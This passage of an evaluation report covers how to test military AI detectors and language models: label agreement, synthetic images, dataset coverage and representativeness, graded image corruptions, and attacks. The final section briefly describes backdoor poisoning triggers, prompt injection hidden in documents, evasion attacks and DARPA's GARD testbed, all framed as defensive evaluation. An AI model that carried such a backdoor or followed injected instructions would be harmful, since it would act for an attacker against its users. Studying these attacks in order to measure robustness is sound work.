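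Two people can check labels by marking the same sample independently, with a third to settle disagreements. For boxes, they can use the rule the ministry already has for matching a detector's box to a labeller's. Simple agreement can be misleading for categories, because two people who both choose the commonest category most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

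> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two labellers agree on the level of concealment for 90 percent of vehicles, and each puts 80 percent of vehicles in the first category, 15 percent in the second and 5 percent in the third. They would agree on 66.5 percent by chance (0.8² + 0.15² + 0.05²), so kappa is about 0.70. If kappa is much lower for concealment than for the other factors, the definition of concealment is probably too vague.

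Label errors also limit what a test can confirm. If 2 percent of the class labels are wrong, a perfect classifier will score about 98 percent, so the test cannot confirm an accuracy of 99 percent. Automatic labelling saves a lot of work but introduces errors. The landmine researchers cite an earlier study in which software copied outlines from visible-light pictures to matching multispectral ones, which cut labelling time by 87.8 percent but reduced detection accuracy by 6.7 percent. That may be acceptable for training images, but it is riskier for test images, because evaluators judge every system against those labels. Even widely used labels can be inaccurate. Li, Yang and colleagues took their outlines of the MSTAR vehicles from a public set computed from 3D models, and some of these outlines do not fully match the radar images.

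The makers should record the individual vehicle, site, pass, time, sensor, distance and weather for each image. Later users need the vehicle and pass to avoid putting near-identical images in both the training and test data. They also need to know how the images were counted. The published size of ATRNet-STAR is 194,324 images, but Shaya found that this counts every image twice, in two coordinate systems. A record of known gaps is also useful, for example that there are no images of tracked vehicles in the desert.

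### Synthetic images and their gap from real ones

Synthetic images can show combinations that crews cannot record, such as an opponent's newest vehicle in a town it has never entered. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) explains that developers who render a 3D model can choose the vehicle's pose, the camera, the background and the light. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review from Dutch and Swedish defence research institutes, describes how developers can use such images to add variety to training data, or to change one condition at a time to find out why a detector fails. The gap between synthetic and real images limits both uses.

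The usual way to measure this gap is to train a system on synthetic images and test it on real ones. Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025), in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, gave two radar simulators the same 3D models and tested the resulting classifiers on MSTAR. Accuracy was 80.6 percent with one simulator, 86.4 percent with the other and 87.9 percent with both, so the choice of simulator alone changed accuracy by almost six points. They used 3D models from the internet instead of matching them closely to the actual vehicles, which is closer to what an army facing an unfamiliar opponent would have to do. They report similar results on other real images that the team training the classifiers had never seen. Networks trained on MSTAR itself reach 99 percent, perhaps partly because they can use the clues in the grass, which the simulated images lack.

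Simulations that closely match real images can give too optimistic a picture of a classifier's accuracy. SAMPLE, a public dataset, pairs real radar images of vehicles with simulations based on detailed information about those vehicles. Classifiers trained on the simulations correctly identified almost 95 percent of the real images. But *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy fell to 66 percent in slightly less favourable conditions. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) observes that even these careful simulations have plainer backgrounds than the real images.

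The landmine study tested how much real training data synthetic images could replace. The researchers scored detectors by mean average precision, which accounts for both missed mines and false alarms. When they replaced half of the real images with rendered scenes, or with real images altered by a generative network, the score fell by only 1.7 to 2.6 percent. When they instead used rendered scenes altered by the same network, it fell by 17.3 to 19.9 percent. Adding all the synthetic images to the full real set raised one detector's score from 71.4 to 76.3 percent, but the other detector did best on real images alone.

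These experiments all concern training. Evaluators who want to use synthetic images as test items also need to know whether scores on them match scores on real images. In a 2026 study, Camus, Monteux and colleagues made synthetic counterparts of the MSTAR test images and altered them slightly to make them harder. Their classifiers averaged 93.6 percent on the altered synthetic images and about 87 percent on the real ones, so they would pass a 90 percent threshold on the synthetic test but fail it on the real one.

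The same synthetic images were still useful for comparisons. The researchers changed only the ground under the vehicles and found that classifiers trained on one surface lost 3.7 points on average when tested on others. MSTAR could not have shown this because, as far as the researchers know, all its vehicles stood in the same field. The ministry could likewise use synthetic images to find which conditions make its detector less accurate, and real images to check whether it reaches 90 percent.

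A check of synthetic images against real ones is valid only for the conditions it includes. *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024) built infrared scenes to match real video of military vehicles, but used only night-time frames because sunlight complicates rendering. A close match in those frames would not be evidence that the synthetic scenes are accurate in daylight.

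### Test questions for language models

Confounding and wrong labels can also spoil a test set for a language model, which consists of questions and reference answers. EdgeRunner AI, a company whose product runs language models on laptops and other local devices, built four such sets on military subjects. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) used them to compare the company's own model with OpenAI's GPT-5, then one of the leading models. The researchers all worked for EdgeRunner AI, so they had a commercial interest in the result.

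They grade test sets by how much human expertise went into them. For a gold set, subject experts write every question and answer without AI. For a silver set, AI helps to write or select the material and experts verify it. A bronze set comes from the company's researchers and has no expert review, so they use it only during development.

| Test set | Grade | Questions | Who wrote or checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
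| Cyber operations | Gold | 142 | Written by one former US Army cyber expert |
| Combat arms | Silver | 180 | Checked by three US Army officers |
| Combat medic | Silver | 446 | Checked by three US Army officers |
| General military knowledge | Silver | 5,000 | Checked by three US Army officers |

The grades are a handy way to describe label quality, but they are based only on how the makers produced a set, not on how many errors remain. One expert wrote the whole gold set, and FitzGerald and colleagues report no independent check of it. They say the officers have 45 years of combined experience but mention no medical qualifications, which would be relevant to the combat medic questions.

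The silver sets could also favour EdgeRunner's model over GPT-5, because the same automated process produced both the sets and the model's training data, though with substantially different instructions. The team removed identical and very similar items, but the remaining questions could still resemble the training data in their wording or in the choice of what to ask.

The results are compatible with such an advantage but do not establish it. With both models set to medium reasoning, EdgeRunner's model made about 5 percent fewer errors than GPT-5 on the 5,000 silver questions, a statistically significant difference. On the gold set it made 39 percent more errors, but with only 142 questions a difference of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.42). The company describes the overall result as parity, but the gold set is too small to support that because it could miss a substantial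 difference between the models.

FitzGerald and colleagues keep all four sets hidden for national security reasons, but invite US service members and civil servants to request an audit. An audit could find wrong answers and leading questions. But to find out whether the silver sets favour the company's model, a buyer would probably need its own experts to write several hundred new questions without seeing the company's.

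## Measuring whether a dataset is representative

Once the ministry's evaluators have labelled images, they need to check whether those images represent the conditions in which the detector will work. A dataset is representative in range if it contains every relevant condition, and representative in frequency if each condition is as common in the dataset as in the field. Evaluators measure range by coverage, which is the share of relevant conditions, or combinations of conditions, that appear in the dataset. They measure frequency by comparing percentages, such as the share of images that show desert with the share of flights that cross desert.

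### Range and frequency

A dataset can cover all the expected conditions without including them in realistic proportions. Suppose the ministry expects 70 percent of the vehicles its drones meet to be on farmland, 25 percent in towns and 5 percent in the desert, but its dataset has equal numbers from each terrain and therefore far too much desert. A detector that finds 95 percent of vehicles on farmland, 90 percent in towns and 60 percent in the desert would average about 82 percent on this dataset and 92 percent in the field. It would fail the ministry's 90 percent test even though it would meet the requirement in the field.

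Random sampling from real flights has the opposite problem. It gets the percentages roughly right but may miss rare conditions. If a combination of conditions occurs in one image in 200, a random sample of 200 images has about a 37 percent chance of missing it entirely (0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.367).

Different parts of the ministry's claim need different properties in the dataset. The 90 percent average is weighted by how often the force expects to meet each condition, so the dataset's frequencies must match those in the field, or evaluators must at least know the field frequencies so they can reweight the scores. The floor of 75 percent for each value needs range, meaning enough images of each value to measure performance on it, regardless of field frequencies. Range also matters more for the claim about attackers, because they can choose to move their trucks at twilight even if twilight flights have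 been rare. If the ministry can plan only one collection, it should probably aim for range, because evaluators can correct for too many desert images afterwards but can't calculate a desert score without any.

DataEval, a library for checking datasets that is available to Pentagon testers, treats coverage and representativeness as separate properties. Its *Dataset Bias and Coverage* uses "covered" for a dataset's range and "representative" only for a dataset that matches the conditions in the field and how often they occur. OpenTeams' *Using JATIC tools* lists DataEval among the tools of JATIC, which Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* describes as the CDAO's effort to develop common software for testing AI models.

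### Counting pairs of conditions

The ministry's five factors have only 17 values, so evaluators can easily check that each value appears in a dataset. But a dataset could contain desert images and twilight images and still have no images of the desert at twilight. Software testers have a similar problem, because some settings cause a fault only in combination. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (Cody and Freeman, 2023) cites evidence that most software faults come from interactions between two, three or four components. Testers can therefore catch most faults by checking these small combinations instead of every possible combination of all the settings.

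Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, apply the same idea to data. They define t-way combinatorial coverage, where t is the number of factors in each combination:

> CCᵗ(D) = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|

Uᵗ is the set of all valid combinations of t values from different factors, Dᵗ is the set of those that appear in dataset D, and the bars stand for the number of combinations in a set. With t = 2, the formula gives the share of valid pairs that the dataset contains.

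The ministry's factors have 4 vehicle classes, 3 terrains, 3 kinds of light, 4 ranges and 3 levels of concealment. To count the pairs, evaluators multiply the numbers of values for every two factors and add the results:

> (4×3) + (4×3) + (4×4) + (4×3) + (3×3) + (3×4) + (3×3) + (3×4) + (3×3) + (4×3) = 115

Suppose that the dataset after the first season of flights contains 92 of these pairs. Its pairwise coverage is 92/115 = 0.80. The flight log explains the 23 missing pairs:

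- The crews never flew at twilight, so the dataset lacks all 14 pairs that include it.
- They spent one sunny day in the desert and filmed only unconcealed cars and trucks with sharp shadows, from less than 1,000 metres. This accounts for seven more pairs, such as desert with tracked armoured vehicles.
- They never filmed either class of armoured vehicle from beyond 1,500 metres, which accounts for the last two.

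Pairwise coverage is a fairly weak requirement. One picture of one vehicle contains ten pairs, so 16 well-chosen pictures could cover all 115, although they would include fewer than 4 percent of the 432 full combinations. A dataset could have perfect pairwise coverage without any image of a half-hidden pickup in the desert at twilight, because that is a combination of four values. The ministry could ask for coverage of triples, but there are 387 of those. The evidence from software may also not fully apply to detectors. Faults in ordinary programs are often deterministic, so a test with the right combination of inputs reveals them every time, whereas a detector may find one half-hidden pickup and miss the next.

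### From missing pairs to a collection list

The missing pairs tell the crews what to film next. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (2018) treats this as a problem of finding a small set of new items that fills the gaps. It uses a greedy algorithm, which at each step picks the item that fills the most remaining gaps. For the ministry, the first choice is a partly hidden wheeled armoured vehicle in the desert at twilight, filmed from beyond 1,500 metres, which adds eight pairs at once. Four more recordings complete the list:

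| Vehicle | Terrain | Light | Range | Concealment | New pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled armoured | Desert | Twilight | 1,500–2,000 m | Up to half | 8 |
| Tracked armoured | Desert | Twilight | 1,000–1,500 m | More than half | 6 |
| Car or pickup | Farmland | Twilight | 200–500 m | None | 4 |
| Truck | Town | Twilight | 500–1,000 m | None | 3 |
| Tracked armoured | Desert | Sun up without sharp shadows | 1,500–2,000 m | None | 2 |

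The list cannot be shorter, because twilight has to appear with four vehicle classes and the desert also needs a daytime recording without sharp shadows.

These five recordings would raise pairwise coverage to 1.00, but the ministry should treat them as a minimum. Four twilight images are far too few to test the 75 percent floor. Filming only what is on the list would also reintroduce the confounding described in the previous section, since every twilight car would be on farmland and every twilight truck in a town. The crews could avoid this by using the list to choose their trips and filming every class of vehicle at each site.

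*Assessing and Remedying Coverage* notes that covering every combination may be impractical when data are expensive. If the ministry cannot get a tracked vehicle to a desert, it could record the gap or narrow the claim to exclude that combination.

### Comparing two datasets

Evaluators also need to compare datasets with each other, for example to learn which conditions in the test set were missing from a supplier's training data. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed a coverage measure for such comparisons, now called set difference combinatorial coverage:

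> SDCCᵗ(T, S) = |Tᵗ \ Sᵗ| / |Tᵗ|

Here T might be the test data and S the training data, and Tᵗ \ Sᵗ is the set of combinations that appear in T but not in S. The result is 0 if the training data contain every combination in the test data, and 1 if they contain none of them. The order matters, because SDCCᵗ(S, T) is the share of training combinations missing from the test data.

The measure requires only a list of conditions for each dataset. A supplier could provide this list without handing over its images or model, which makes the measure useful to governments that buy models without full rights to them.

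An early application compared aerial scenes from two parts of California. Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024), in a presentation also called *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, report that a model trained on images from the south did worse in the north, while a model trained in the north did not get worse in the south. The southern images lacked 12 percent of the combinations in the northern images (a set difference of 0.12), and the northern images lacked 2 percent of those in the southern images (0.02). The set difference was therefore larger in the direction where performance fell, but this was only one pair of regions, and the result would match by chance half the time.

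### The rotated digits

Cody and colleagues ran a larger test on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They took 1,000 images of each digit and made rotated copies at six angles from 15 to 90 degrees. They trained a neural network on 9,000 of the upright images, then tested it on the other 1,000 and on the 10,000 rotated images at each angle.

To calculate coverage, the researchers described every image by four factors. The first three were the digit, whether that digit normally contains a closed loop (as 0, 6, 8 and 9 do), and the amount of ink, grouped into four bands. The fourth came from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images into a few numbers and reconstruct them. They reduced those numbers to two coordinates, divided the map into 25 squares and recorded which square each image fell in. With four factors, each image contains six pairs of factor values.

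| Rotation | Accuracy | Share of upright pairs missing from rotated images | Share of rotated pairs missing from upright images | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 15° | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| 30° | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| 45° | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| 60° | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
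| 75° | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 90° | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

Accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.17 as the digits were rotated to 90 degrees, while the set difference in the third column rose steadily to 0.28. That column counts pairs from the upright images that no longer appear after rotation, but a buyer would usually want to know how many pairs in the field were missing from training. The fourth column gives that figure, which stayed between 0.05 and 0.10. It was no higher at 75 degrees than at 15, although accuracy dropped from 0.95 to 0.20 between those angles, so it would have given a ministry almost no warning of the drop.

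The results for individual images are more useful. The researchers called an image uncovered if at least one of its six pairs was missing from the upright images. At 45 degrees, 1,683 of the 10,000 images were uncovered, and the network classified 18 percent of them correctly, compared with 49 percent of the covered images. Covered images also did better at every other angle. The combinations themselves seem to matter, because the gap shrank when the researchers counted every image in a square as uncovered if any image in it was. At 45 degrees, the network then classified 55 percent of covered images correctly and 39 percent of uncovered ones, and at 75 and 90 degrees the images counted as uncovered did slightly better.

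Evaluators could use this coverage measure to pick out difficult test images, but a model may still fail on images that count as covered. When digits were rotated by 90 degrees, the network classified only 21 percent of the covered images correctly. The four factors did not record the angle of rotation, so an image could count as covered even though the network had never seen a digit lying on its side. If angle had been a fifth factor, every rotated image would have counted as uncovered.

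Whether the measure worked for whole datasets also depended on the choice of factors. In initial experiments without the autoencoder's map, Cody and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and error, because the other three factors hardly change when a digit is rotated. They knew the test images would differ from the training images in rotation, so they added the map as a factor that depended on it. A ministry that sends a detector to a new country often doesn't know how the new images will differ, and may leave out the factor that causes the failures.

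They also tested whether wider coverage in training makes a network more robust. They trained one network on images at 15 degrees and another on images at 0, 15 and 30 degrees. Of 30,000 test images at 30, 45 and 60 degrees, 1,337 were uncovered for the first network and 232 for the second. Accuracy on covered images was 75 percent for the first and 85 percent for the second. Wider coverage may have helped, but the second network also had a third more training images, and its training included one of the three test angles. The set difference between training and test images was 0.078 for the first network and 0.070 for the second. It barely reflected the nearly sixfold fall in uncovered images because it counts each missing pair once, regardless of how many test images contain that pair.

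### The dispute over coverage and error

Cody and colleagues presented these results partly as a reply to critics. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, had criticised a trend of measuring coverage inside a network. In ordinary software, testers record which lines of code their tests run, because a line that never runs could contain an undetected fault. Some researchers had proposed similarly recording which of a network's artificial neurons the test images activate, and how strongly.

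Li and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt that high coverage exposes faults. First, if testers divide the possible activations finely, natural images occupy very few of the divisions, while adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause an error) are found in almost all of them. Methods that search for high coverage therefore tend to produce adversarial examples. The errors found this way probably come from the search for adversarial inputs, so they are poor evidence that high coverage itself exposes faults. Second, in initial experiments on natural images, Li and colleagues found no correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of errors in it.

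Cody and colleagues replied that set difference coverage avoids the first problem because it compares two sets of natural images with each other, not with every conceivable input. This is a good answer for their own measure, but their claim that their results "clearly falsify" the finding of no correlation goes too far. Li and colleagues had measured activity inside networks, while the MNIST study measured properties of the images, so both findings can be true. Cody and colleagues argue that looking at the data is equivalent to looking at a network's input layer, but that layer receives pixels, not facts such as whether a digit has a loop. The MNIST result also came from seven angles in one dataset and disappeared without one factor, so it could not settle the question even for coverage of conditions.

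The later study by Cody and Freeman extended the evidence to six public datasets, on subjects including wine, rice and breast cancer. They compared the training data separately with the test items that a classifier got right and with those it got wrong. In nearly all cases the coverage differences were not the same for the two groups, and they took this as evidence that coverage can predict errors. But the group of errors is usually much smaller, and a smaller group will leave out more of the combinations in the training data, whatever caused the errors. The method they describe does not make the groups equal in size, so part of the effect may come from size alone. This would also help to explain why the effect was larger for more accurate classifiers, which make fewer errors.

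Cody and Freeman acknowledge earlier evidence that the usefulness of coverage is "highly dataset-dependent". They tried to reduce this dependence by using algorithms to learn new factors that separate the classes better. In 18 comparisons, the best of three such algorithms did better than the original factors ten times, about as well five times and worse three times, with all three worse results on the rice data. The algorithms had learned from all the data, including the labels of the test items, so a buyer who must choose factors before testing would probably see less benefit.

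Researchers still disagree about coverage inside networks. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* finds that a leading measure lacks basic properties of a coverage measure. For instance, its value can depend on the order of the tests. The ministry does not need to wait for this dispute to end, because it is checking whether the dataset contains the conditions in its claim, and it can count those without assuming that coverage predicts error. Using a coverage figure in place of an accuracy test does require that assumption, and the evidence for it is weak.

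### Finding the factors that matter

Evaluators should test which factors affect the system. Lanus, Lee and Freeman describe an experiment on RarePlanes, a public set of satellite images of aircraft, in which they left some conditions out of the training data and checked whether the model did worse on them. Leaving out a biome (a type of vegetation zone) or an hour of the day clearly affected both precision, which falls with false alarms, and recall, which falls with missed aircraft. Image resolution also had an effect. The satellite's viewing angle had no significant effect, and season had one on recall but not on precision. The ministry could run the same experiment on its detector before paying for more flights. It should be slow to drop a factor just because its effect was not significant, since a small experiment can miss a real effect.

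DataEval can look for gaps without anyone first choosing which factors to check. It passes each image through an existing network that turns it into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar images should have similar embeddings, so DataEval flags images with few close neighbours. One of its two methods uses a fixed distance as the cutoff, and the other flags a set percentage of the images, starting with the most isolated. The second method can help users choose what to collect next, but its percentage cannot serve as a coverage score because the user picks it in advance.

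This approach could reveal a condition that nobody thought to list, such as dust on the lens. But it depends on the network that produces the embeddings, which may produce nearly identical embeddings for two kinds of armoured vehicle. It also cannot detect a condition that is missing from the whole dataset. DataEval gives the example of a vehicle dataset from urban, suburban and rural areas, all filmed in daylight with the same sensor. Each area might look well covered, and no isolated image would reveal that night is missing. A separate check of how varied the embeddings are overall could suggest a problem, but someone would still have to identify it.

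Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that a model learns from repeated examples, so a single appearance of a pair in its training data may not influence it. In a pilot study on one public dataset, they made some combinations more common than others and trained several simple classifiers. The imbalance sometimes improved performance and sometimes reduced it, and adding more data did not always remove the effect. Standard measures of each factor's importance did not predict which imbalances would affect performance. A ministry that sees 100 percent pairwise coverage in a supplier's training data should therefore also ask how many images contain each pair.

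### When nobody knows the field frequencies

To check frequency, the ministry needs to know how common each condition is in the field, and usually it has only a guess and a few observations. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, developed a method for self-driving vehicles that reports the mismatch as an interval instead of one number. It begins with a guess about how common each condition is, perhaps from experts or weather records, and then updates the guess with observations. The updated estimate depends on how much weight the guess gets:

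> estimated share = (s × guessed share + sightings in this condition) / (s + all sightings)

The weight s, called the prior strength, is the number of sightings that the guess is worth. Nobody knows its correct value, so the researchers use a range, such as 5 to 20. For each end of the range they calculate the distance between the dataset and the estimated field:

> distance = ½ × Σ |share in dataset − estimated share in field|

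The sum (Σ) runs over all conditions. The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the dataset and the field have no conditions in common. A distance of 0.19 means the dataset and the estimate differ by at most 19 percentage points on the share of any condition or group of conditions.

Suppose the ministry plans for a new region and guesses that 50 percent of vehicles there will be on farmland, 20 percent in the desert and 30 percent in towns. Its dataset has a third of each. The first reconnaissance flights spot 20 vehicles, with 4 on farmland, 12 in the desert and 4 in towns. If the ministry gives its guess the same weight as 5 sightings, the estimated share of desert is (5 × 0.2 + 12) / 25 = 52 percent, and the distance from the dataset is 0.19. If it gives the guess the weight of 20 sightings, the estimate for desert is 40 percent and the distance is 0.08. The ministry would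 report an interval from 0.08 to 0.19. An interval that wide suggests it needs more flights before it trusts either figure.

After 200 sightings in the same proportions, the interval would run from 0.23 to 0.26, which is narrower than the first interval but entirely outside it. The first interval allowed for doubt about the weight of the guess, but not for an inaccurate guess or for chance in a sample of only 20 vehicles. The full method can also use a range of guesses, which would widen the interval. The ministry should use a range whenever its experts disagree.

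Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues illustrate the method with 1,600 invented driving scenarios, described by five factors with two values each, which make 32 combinations. They deliberately included more bad weather, night driving and other difficult conditions than they expected on the road. The distance still came out between 0.0011 and 0.0045, which they interpret as a mismatch of less than half a percent. This is surprisingly small given the deliberate skew. The distances for prior strengths of 5, 10 and 20 rise almost exactly as they would if the researchers had also used the scenarios' own counts as the field observations. In that case the dataset and the field would agree almost by construction, so the example shows how the calculation works but is not evidence that such a dataset is representative. The researchers warn that test scenarios and field estimates often come from the same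 limited data, which can hide shared biases.

### What aviation guidance asks for

Aviation regulators have gone further than most in asking for both properties. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on machine learning in aircraft that uses "completeness" for range and "representativeness" for frequency. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, a study from the German Aerospace Center, identify four relevant items:

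| EASA item | What the developer has to provide |
|---|---|
| DA-04 | Written quality requirements for training, validation and test data, including completeness, representativeness and a record of where the data came from |
| DM-07-2 | Evidence that the data follow the distribution laid down for the operating conditions |
| DM-08 | A check that the test data cover the whole operating domain, with the necessary completeness and representativeness |
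| LM-16 | Coverage of pairs of operating parameters |

The guidance does not say how large a mismatch is acceptable. Stefani and colleagues therefore propose their own procedure and try it on 1.97 million rows of data from simulated encounters between aircraft. They divide the range of each parameter into intervals, usually 100, and first require at least one data point in each. They then compare the data with a target distribution, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence among other measures:

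> D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

P(x) is the target share of interval x and Q(x) is its share in the data. The divergence is 0 if the two match, and it grows quickly when very little of the data falls in an interval that is common in the target. Stefani and colleagues treat values below 0.15 as good and values of 0.5 or more as a failure.

The data on relative altitude, the height difference between the two aircraft, filled 89.65 percent of the intervals, but their divergence from the target was 1.04. Most of the simulated aircraft were within 500 feet of each other in height, while the target spread them over a range of 2,800 feet in either direction. The data therefore covered the range fairly well but matched the target frequencies poorly. It is less clear whether the data or the target was at fault, because the target was an assumption based on expert knowledge, and Stefani and colleagues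 acknowledge that real encounters of this kind are concentrated at small height differences. They use a single target for each parameter, whereas an interval like the one from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues would have shown how much the result depended on that assumption.

EASA's guidance names the chi-squared test, which checks whether data follow a given distribution, as one way to show that a dataset is representative. In the simulated data, even the time until the aircraft would be closest failed the test, despite matching its target almost perfectly, because with so many data points the test detects differences far too small to matter. Stefani and colleagues replaced it with Cramér's V, which divides the same statistic by the number of data points and takes the square root, so that it measures the size of a difference instead of the strength of the evidence for one. Cramér's V rated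 altitude "good", a better result than the divergence gave, partly because the divergence penalises empty intervals much more heavily. Stefani and colleagues therefore require both measures to be acceptable, so that a developer can't pass by choosing the more favourable one after seeing the results.

They also check each parameter separately, which can miss confounding. For example, the shares of tanks and of desert images might both match those in the field even though every tank is in the desert. Checking pairs of parameters would show that there are no tanks elsewhere. But if a single tank appeared on farmland, pairwise coverage would be complete again, and only comparing how often each pair occurs would reveal the problem.

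A companion study, *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), requires every relevant combination of all the parameters to appear at least once, which is stricter than covering every pair. To make this feasible, the researchers remove combinations that are physically impossible or cannot affect safety. For instance, two aircraft that are seconds from their closest point and thousands of feet apart in height do not have time to collide. Such rules removed about 60 percent of the combinations. The procedure then lists the uncovered combinations, and developers create simulations of them until none remain. Stefani and colleagues describe full coverage as necessary for correct behaviour but not sufficient, since a system can still fail in conditions that were tested.

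Removing combinations also raises the coverage score, so developers need a reason for each removal. Stefani and colleagues keep any combination whose relevance is uncertain. If the ministry instead removed 10 of its 23 missing pairs because they seemed unlikely, its coverage would rise from 0.80 to 0.88 (92/105) without any new images.

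## Adding natural corruptions and deliberate attacks

Even a dataset that covers every pair of conditions may consist mostly of images taken from a steady drone in clear air, when nobody was trying to fool the software. To test robustness, evaluators corrupt copies of these images by measured amounts and then attack the detector. Adding haze or noise does not move the vehicles in an image, so the original labels remain valid and evaluators can reuse one labelled image for dozens of conditions.

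### Graded corruptions

A corruption is a change to an image that imitates a natural fault, such as haze, motion blur or sensor noise. Evaluators apply each corruption at several strengths, called severities, and plot the system's score against severity. For haze, they commonly calculate the new brightness of each pixel with a formula from atmospheric optics:

> I = J × t + A × (1 − t)

J is the pixel's brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the haze, and t is the share of the scene's light that reaches the camera. Suppose a truck has a brightness of 0.2, the road 0.6 and the haze 0.7. When t is 0.25, the truck appears at 0.575 and the road at 0.675, so the difference between them shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1.

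The ministry's detector might find 92 percent of vehicles in clear air, 90 percent when t is 0.75, 84 percent at 0.5 and 40 percent at 0.25. These scores average 76.5 percent, just above the ministry's floor of 75. The individual scores are more useful than the average because they show that detection drops below 75 percent somewhere between 0.5 and 0.25, so the evaluators can test more values in that range.

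*AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested three detectors that look for missing people in drone photographs, applying nine corruptions at three severities to two datasets. On one dataset, rain reduced the detectors' recall, the share of people they found, by at most 11 percent. The most severe low-light corruption, which leaves 4.5 percent of the light, made all three detectors miss everyone in both datasets. Vinaykumar and Kamasani compare this severity to dim dusk rather than darkness, so the result matters to a ministry that wants to fly drones at twilight. Operators might not notice the failure, because the detector's output is the same whether it missed everyone or the field was empty.

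A detector gives each possible detection a confidence score and reports those above a threshold. Vinaykumar and Kamasani set the thresholds on clean images and used the same ones for every corruption, since a crew can't retune its detector during a mission. They also confirmed the collapse in low light with a measure that does not depend on the threshold. The whole test ran on one consumer graphics card, so a buyer could afford to repeat it.

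Severity levels are not comparable between corruptions. At the highest severity, simulated smoke and dust reduced contrast by almost the same amount, yet one detector found 39 percent of people in smoke and 6 percent in dust. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) reports an attempt to match new corruptions to an established set by how much they changed the images, but the new ones were still often harsher at the top level. An average over many corruptions therefore depends on the severity the makers chose for each one.

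The result also depends on how much weight each corruption gets. In *REOBench*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested models for overhead imagery with 12 corruptions at five severities. They define the average loss as weighted by how common each corruption is, but their tables weight all 12 equally. The detector that did best on clean images fell from a mean average precision of 71.0 to 62.5 on corrupted ones, slightly below three rivals that had started lower. When they used the same underlying model to classify whole scenes, its accuracy fell from 84.6 to 55.3 percent on average, but to 23.5 percent under motion blur. For a ministry whose drones shake in the wind, the motion blur figure is more relevant than the average.

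It is hard to predict which corruptions will do the most harm. *COD10K-C* (2026), a test on camouflaged objects, found that models kept about 97 percent of their score on clean images in fog, but one of them lost a quarter of its score under motion blur. The fog only changed brightness and contrast, while blur removes the edges that separate a hidden object from its background.

Evaluators also need to check simulated corruptions against real ones. When Vinaykumar and Kamasani ran their detectors on 300 real night-time drone images, the detectors found 2 of 759 people, much as the simulation had suggested. Retraining the detectors on milder simulated darkness improved recall by 0.06 to 0.19 on the darkest simulated images, but the gain did not carry over to the real night images. The ministry should therefore test a detector on real twilight images if the supplier trained it on simulated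 ones.

### Attacks during training and use

Evaluators choose corruptions without a specific model in mind, whereas an attacker looks for changes that make the target model fail. Attackers can act during training or use.

Attacks on training, called poisoning, include the backdoors described earlier, in which a chosen pattern in the input makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer. Evaluators measure accuracy on ordinary images and the backdoor success rate, which is the share of images with the pattern that get that answer. They also report how much of the training data the attacker controlled.

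An attack during use, called evasion, changes the input to a finished model. (For language models the input is usually text, as in prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document.) In the standard laboratory version, the attacker may change every pixel by up to a limit, written ε. Evaluators report robust accuracy:

> robust accuracy = share of test images the model still gets right after the attack, with no change larger than ε

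This is the accuracy against the attack they ran. If a better attack exists, the true figure is lower.

Results also depend on what the attacker knows. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019) adds blind attacks to the white-box and black-box attacks described earlier. In a blind attack, the attacker cannot send test inputs to the system, but develops the attack on another model and hopes that it transfers. This is close to the ministry's threat model, where the attacker knows which published model the developers started from but cannot query the detector. Keeping the detector secret would give little protection if attacks on the published model also work on the detector.

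### DARPA's GARD programme

DARPA asked for proposals for GARD in February 2019, when researchers were breaking defences about as fast as others could publish them. Most defences worked only against particular attacks. DARPA planned four years of work on a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences against broad classes of attack, and a testbed to measure those defences in realistic scenarios. To avoid a conflict of interest, DARPA did not allow any organisation to build both defences and the testbed.

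The programme excluded military systems and datasets. It also excluded robustness to ordinary noise, because attackers may reliably produce inputs that would almost never arise by chance.

The testbed is called Armory. An evaluator writes a configuration file that specifies the dataset, model, attack and defence. Armory then runs the scenario and saves the metrics. It can also save sample images from before and after the attack, along with the model's answers, so that someone else can check what the attack did. Most of its attacks come from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a library that began at IBM. DARPA (2021) describes ART as covering evasion, poisoning, extraction (copying a model) and inference (recovering private information).

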